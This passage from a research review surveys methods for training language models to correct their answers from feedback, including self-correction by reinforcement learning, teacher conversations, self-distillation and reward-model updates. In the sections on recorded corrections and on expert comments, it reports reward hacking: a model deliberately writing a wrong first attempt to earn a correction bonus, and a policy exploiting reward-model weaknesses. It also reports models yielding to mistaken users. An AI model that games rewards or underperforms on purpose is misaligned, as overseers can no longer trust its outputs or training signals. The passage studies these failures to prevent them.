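After three rounds, LLaMA-7B solved 22.5% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 16.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. It answered 37.0% of the date questions correctly, compared with 29.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. On word sorting and logical deduction, it gained between one and three percentage points.

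The share of improvements in the mixture made a great difference, as the table shows for two of the tasks. "Revised" is how often the model tried to improve its own answer on the test.

| Share of improvements in training | Arithmetic: revised | Arithmetic: correct | Logical deduction: revised | Logical deduction: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 23.2% | 0% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 0% | 24.3% | 0.6% | 52.6% |
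| 43% | 3.7% | 22.5% | 23.4% | 48.4% |
| 56% | 8.6% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 45.6% |
| 70% | 18.9% | 18.7% | 59.5% | 45.6% |

With too many improvements in the data, the model began to alter answers that were already correct. A little arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose that a fraction p of first answers are right, and that the model repairs a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Revising then changes the accuracy by

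$$\Delta = (1-p)\,f - p\,b$$

If revising fixes 30% of wrong answers (f = 0.3) and breaks 10% of right ones (b = 0.1), it raises accuracy by 10 points when half the first answers are right, but lowers it by 6 points when 90% are. A model's ability to leave an answer unchanged therefore matters more as the model improves.

The most accurate model on both tasks rarely revised its answers. In a variant that kept all the model's own correct attempts, accuracy on the date questions reached 68.8% after three rounds, and the model never tried to revise. Either the corrections or the additional correct solutions seem to have taught the model to avoid the mistakes, but the experiment can't fully separate the two. Yu and colleagues conclude that giving useful feedback on an answer may be harder to learn than giving the right answer directly.

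### Why recorded corrections can teach the wrong lesson

Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to imitate a stronger model correcting its own mistakes. It did worse on all four tasks than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. On arithmetic, its accuracy was 11.7%, compared with 16.8%.

They attribute the failure to the kinds of mistakes in the training data. One problem was to add (4 − 0 × −1 × 8 + 6) and (0 + 4 + 9 × 5 × −2), and the correct answer is −76. Codex put brackets around 0 + 6 after the minus sign without changing the plus to a minus, and got −88. LLaMA-7B evaluated the product of 0, −1 and 8 as 8, omitted the factor −2, and got 15. Learning to correct sign errors does not teach a model to notice a missing factor. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the training data come from situations other than those the model will face. Distribution shift can also arise when the recorded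 mistakes are the model's own, because training changes the model and therefore the mistakes it makes.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a second failure, behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing. Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift because the model practises on drafts it has just written, but the standard version, which rewards the second attempt, collapsed in the same way. The reward is 1 if the second attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a model earns 1 whether it repeats a correct first answer or corrects a wrong one. Both habits work equally well on the training problems, and repeating is easier to learn.

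One could instead add a bonus for progress and reward r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁). With α = 1, correcting a mistake earns 2, repeating a right answer earns 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1. But the model then earns the most by getting the first attempt wrong and correcting it. The bonus is safe only if something else keeps the model from worsening its first attempt, such as a penalty for drifting from what the original model would have written. The paper's own remedy, SCoRe, explicitly encourages correction by training in two stages, and uses only data that the model generates itself.

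A model trained to imitate whole chains can pick up the same two habits. It can learn to write a deliberately flawed first draft, because every recorded chain starts with one, or it can learn to make each version nearly a copy of the last.

### Practice with a teacher

A model gains little from a second attempt if it has no new information. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, therefore trained a model in conversation with a teacher that had more information. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on how children learn to learn from other people. The student, Gemma-3-12B-IT, tried to solve a competition mathematics problem. The teacher, another language model, had access to the correct answer and gave guidance but left the student to solve the problem. Each had up to four turns, and the student earned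 a reward if it reached the solution. The reward was multiplied by 0.7 for each additional turn, so the student had an incentive to use its early attempts well.

The team compared reinforcement learning in these conversations with supervised fine-tuning on conversations that had ended well, the conversational version of imitating recorded corrections. Reinforcement learning worked considerably better on new problems. Although the training conversations stopped at four turns, the student kept improving for up to ten turns in testing. Training on mathematics also helped the student use feedback from failed tests when programming, and training on programming helped it use feedback in mathematics.

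In another test, the model received each mathematics problem piece by piece, as it might from a user. The untrained model solved 62.7% of problems given this way, compared with 92.0% when it saw the whole problem at once. Reinforcement learning on single answers raised the first figure only to 63.7%, while fine-tuning on successful conversations raised it to 67.1% and reinforcement learning in conversation raised it to 69.9%. So practice at using feedback taught the model something that practice at getting single answers right did not.

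The teacher could be a copy of the untrained student. A stronger teacher made little difference during training, though it gave more useful help in the test. Cook and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the student on conversations with added questions before the main training. After both stages, it was over five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification. Such questions could help with critiques such as "lacks depth", which don't specify what detail is missing. But the training requires problems with checkable solutions, and the researchers leave open-ended tasks to future work.

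### Learning from oneself with hindsight

Suppose a user complains about a model's answer and the model can then write a better one. The model already had the ability to do so and lacked only the comment. Self-distillation tries to train the model to give the better answer without the comment. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the comment. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

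*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does this with ordinary conversations. If x is the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message, each token of the answer receives the signal

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. The signal is positive if the token looks better in hindsight and negative if it looks worse. In the paper's example a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", and the explanation that the model had added becomes less probable.

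The same calculation works for the draft about Nacho Daddy. These probabilities for the word after "The reviewer values the quality" are invented:

| Next word | Without the comment | With the comment that the review doesn't mention variety | A_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.64 |
| and | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| any other | 0.10 | 0.03 | −1.20 |

Training makes "and" less probable here. In the points about salad and tacos, the comment makes little difference, so A_t stays close to 0. The signal therefore concentrates on the criticised words, which is also the aim of an adjacent pair, but nobody has to write a revision, check its size or strip out tags.

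Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use the corresponding loss over all possible next tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)\right]$$

Here s_t is the text up to position t, z is the comment, and the teacher on the right stays fixed during each update. The divergence is the average of −A_t over the tokens the student might write, which is about 1.0 in the table. Because the student writes the training text, the mistakes in that text are the student's own.

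Their models judge which of two answers is better, and the comments are the one or two sentences in which annotators explained their preference. On subjective types of question, these judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained by reinforcement learning on the verdict alone, while the two methods were about equal on questions with a clear right answer. The words a judge used to name and define its criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the training loss.

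Only some of that signal was useful. Given the comment "difficult to read", the teacher put almost all its probability on "Readability" as the next criterion, which Hong and colleagues think encourages memorising a particular word. At other positions, the comment made the teacher less certain and spread its probability over several suitable criteria. When the team dropped the positions where the comment had increased certainty most, the judges did better on unfamiliar data. A reviser might need the opposite treatment, because a correction such as removing "and variety" should make the model more certain.

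Self-distillation can't teach a model to act on information it doesn't have. If the user in the pasta conversation is vegan, the teacher will recommend a vegan recipe, but a student without that information can only learn to recommend vegan recipes to everybody. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) addresses this by keeping a written list of guesses about each user's preferences. The teacher and student both get the list, but only the teacher also gets the user's next message. The student can then learn to follow a preference when it is listed, instead of applying it to all users.

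Mistaken complaints remain a problem. The teacher is the model as it responds to the comment, so if it gives in to a mistaken user, the student learns the mistake. Evaluations of such training should also account for the finding by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that a judge without access to the comment often prefers the answer that ignored it.

### Comments that train the judge

A comment on one answer usually reflects a standard that applies to many. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use comments to improve the reward model rather than to edit the answers. In two experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, each with a copy of the same model as its reward model. Reinforcement learning worked until the model being trained began to exploit the reward model's weaknesses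 and the expert judged its stories to be getting worse. At that point, or at regular intervals, the researchers collected expert comments on the latest answers, updated the reward model and resumed training.

The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus, standing in for a person. Training directly on its scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements and set the upper limit. The researchers measured how much of the improvement up to that limit each cheaper method achieved:

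| How the comments updated the reward model | Stories: share of the improvement | Fewer expert judgements | Research plans: share of the improvement | Fewer expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written into its instructions | up to 35% | 50 times | up to 35% | 30 times |
| Fine-tuning, economical | about 80% | up to 20 times | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, best result | 100% | 3 times | 100% | 10 times |

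Changing the instructions did not help with the research plans, since an unmodified reward model already achieved 39%. Fine-tuning worked in both experiments. For the stories, a reward model trained only on the expert's scores broke down within 200 steps of reinforcement learning after every update. A model trained with the expert's comments but not the scores did as well as one trained with both. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

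This approach suits faults that can't be traced to a particular passage, such as a dull plot, because nobody needs to know how to repair the story. It also avoids the question of whether a reviser carried out the comment. But it still takes many comments. For the stories, the setting that used the fewest started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in every round. At the pace of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, who needed 455 seconds for two answers, one person would need about 190 hours to write the first 3,000.

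### What each method needs from people

| Source | What people supplied | What models or programs supplied |
|---|---|---|
| *Second Thoughts are Best* | Bad and good responses, in existing datasets | The edits |
| *Chain of Hindsight* | Choices between two answers | Answers and standard labels |
| Jin and colleagues | 1,000 critiques and revisions, each checked by a second person | Three quarters of the drafts |
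| Yu and colleagues | Problems with known answers | Attempts, feedback and corrections |
| Hu and colleagues | Prompts | Drafts, 22,000 critiques and revisions |
| Cook and colleagues | 2,000 problems with known answers | The teacher's side of the conversation |
| *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* | Their normal replies to a chatbot | The answer in hindsight |
| Hong and colleagues | A preference and a sentence or two of explanation | The judge's reasoning |
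| Ye and Benton | Nothing, but comments on thousands of answers in real use | The expert, the answers and the rewards |

None of these studies trained a model to correct itself on chains of single edits made from human critiques. Jin and colleagues had human critiques, but their annotators addressed all the points in one revision. Yu and colleagues used single steps without human critics. CH-Wang and colleagues had both human critiques and single edits, but used them to train a model to give better first answers.

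Their dataset could supply the examples. Each of the 1,303 steps contains a version of the answer, a complaint about one span and a repair, and each of the 277 final versions could serve as an answer to leave alone. Improvements would then make up 82% of the examples, a larger share than in the worst TriPosT setting. Lowering that share to 20% would require about 5,200 examples in which the model changes nothing. The final versions also aren't ideal as answers to leave alone, since each was revised to address only one annotator's complaints, and another reader might find plenty more to fix.

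The drafts do have the advantage of coming from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a developer who trained that model would be correcting the model's own mistakes. This would hold only for the first round of training, because the trained model would write different drafts and people would have to mark those.
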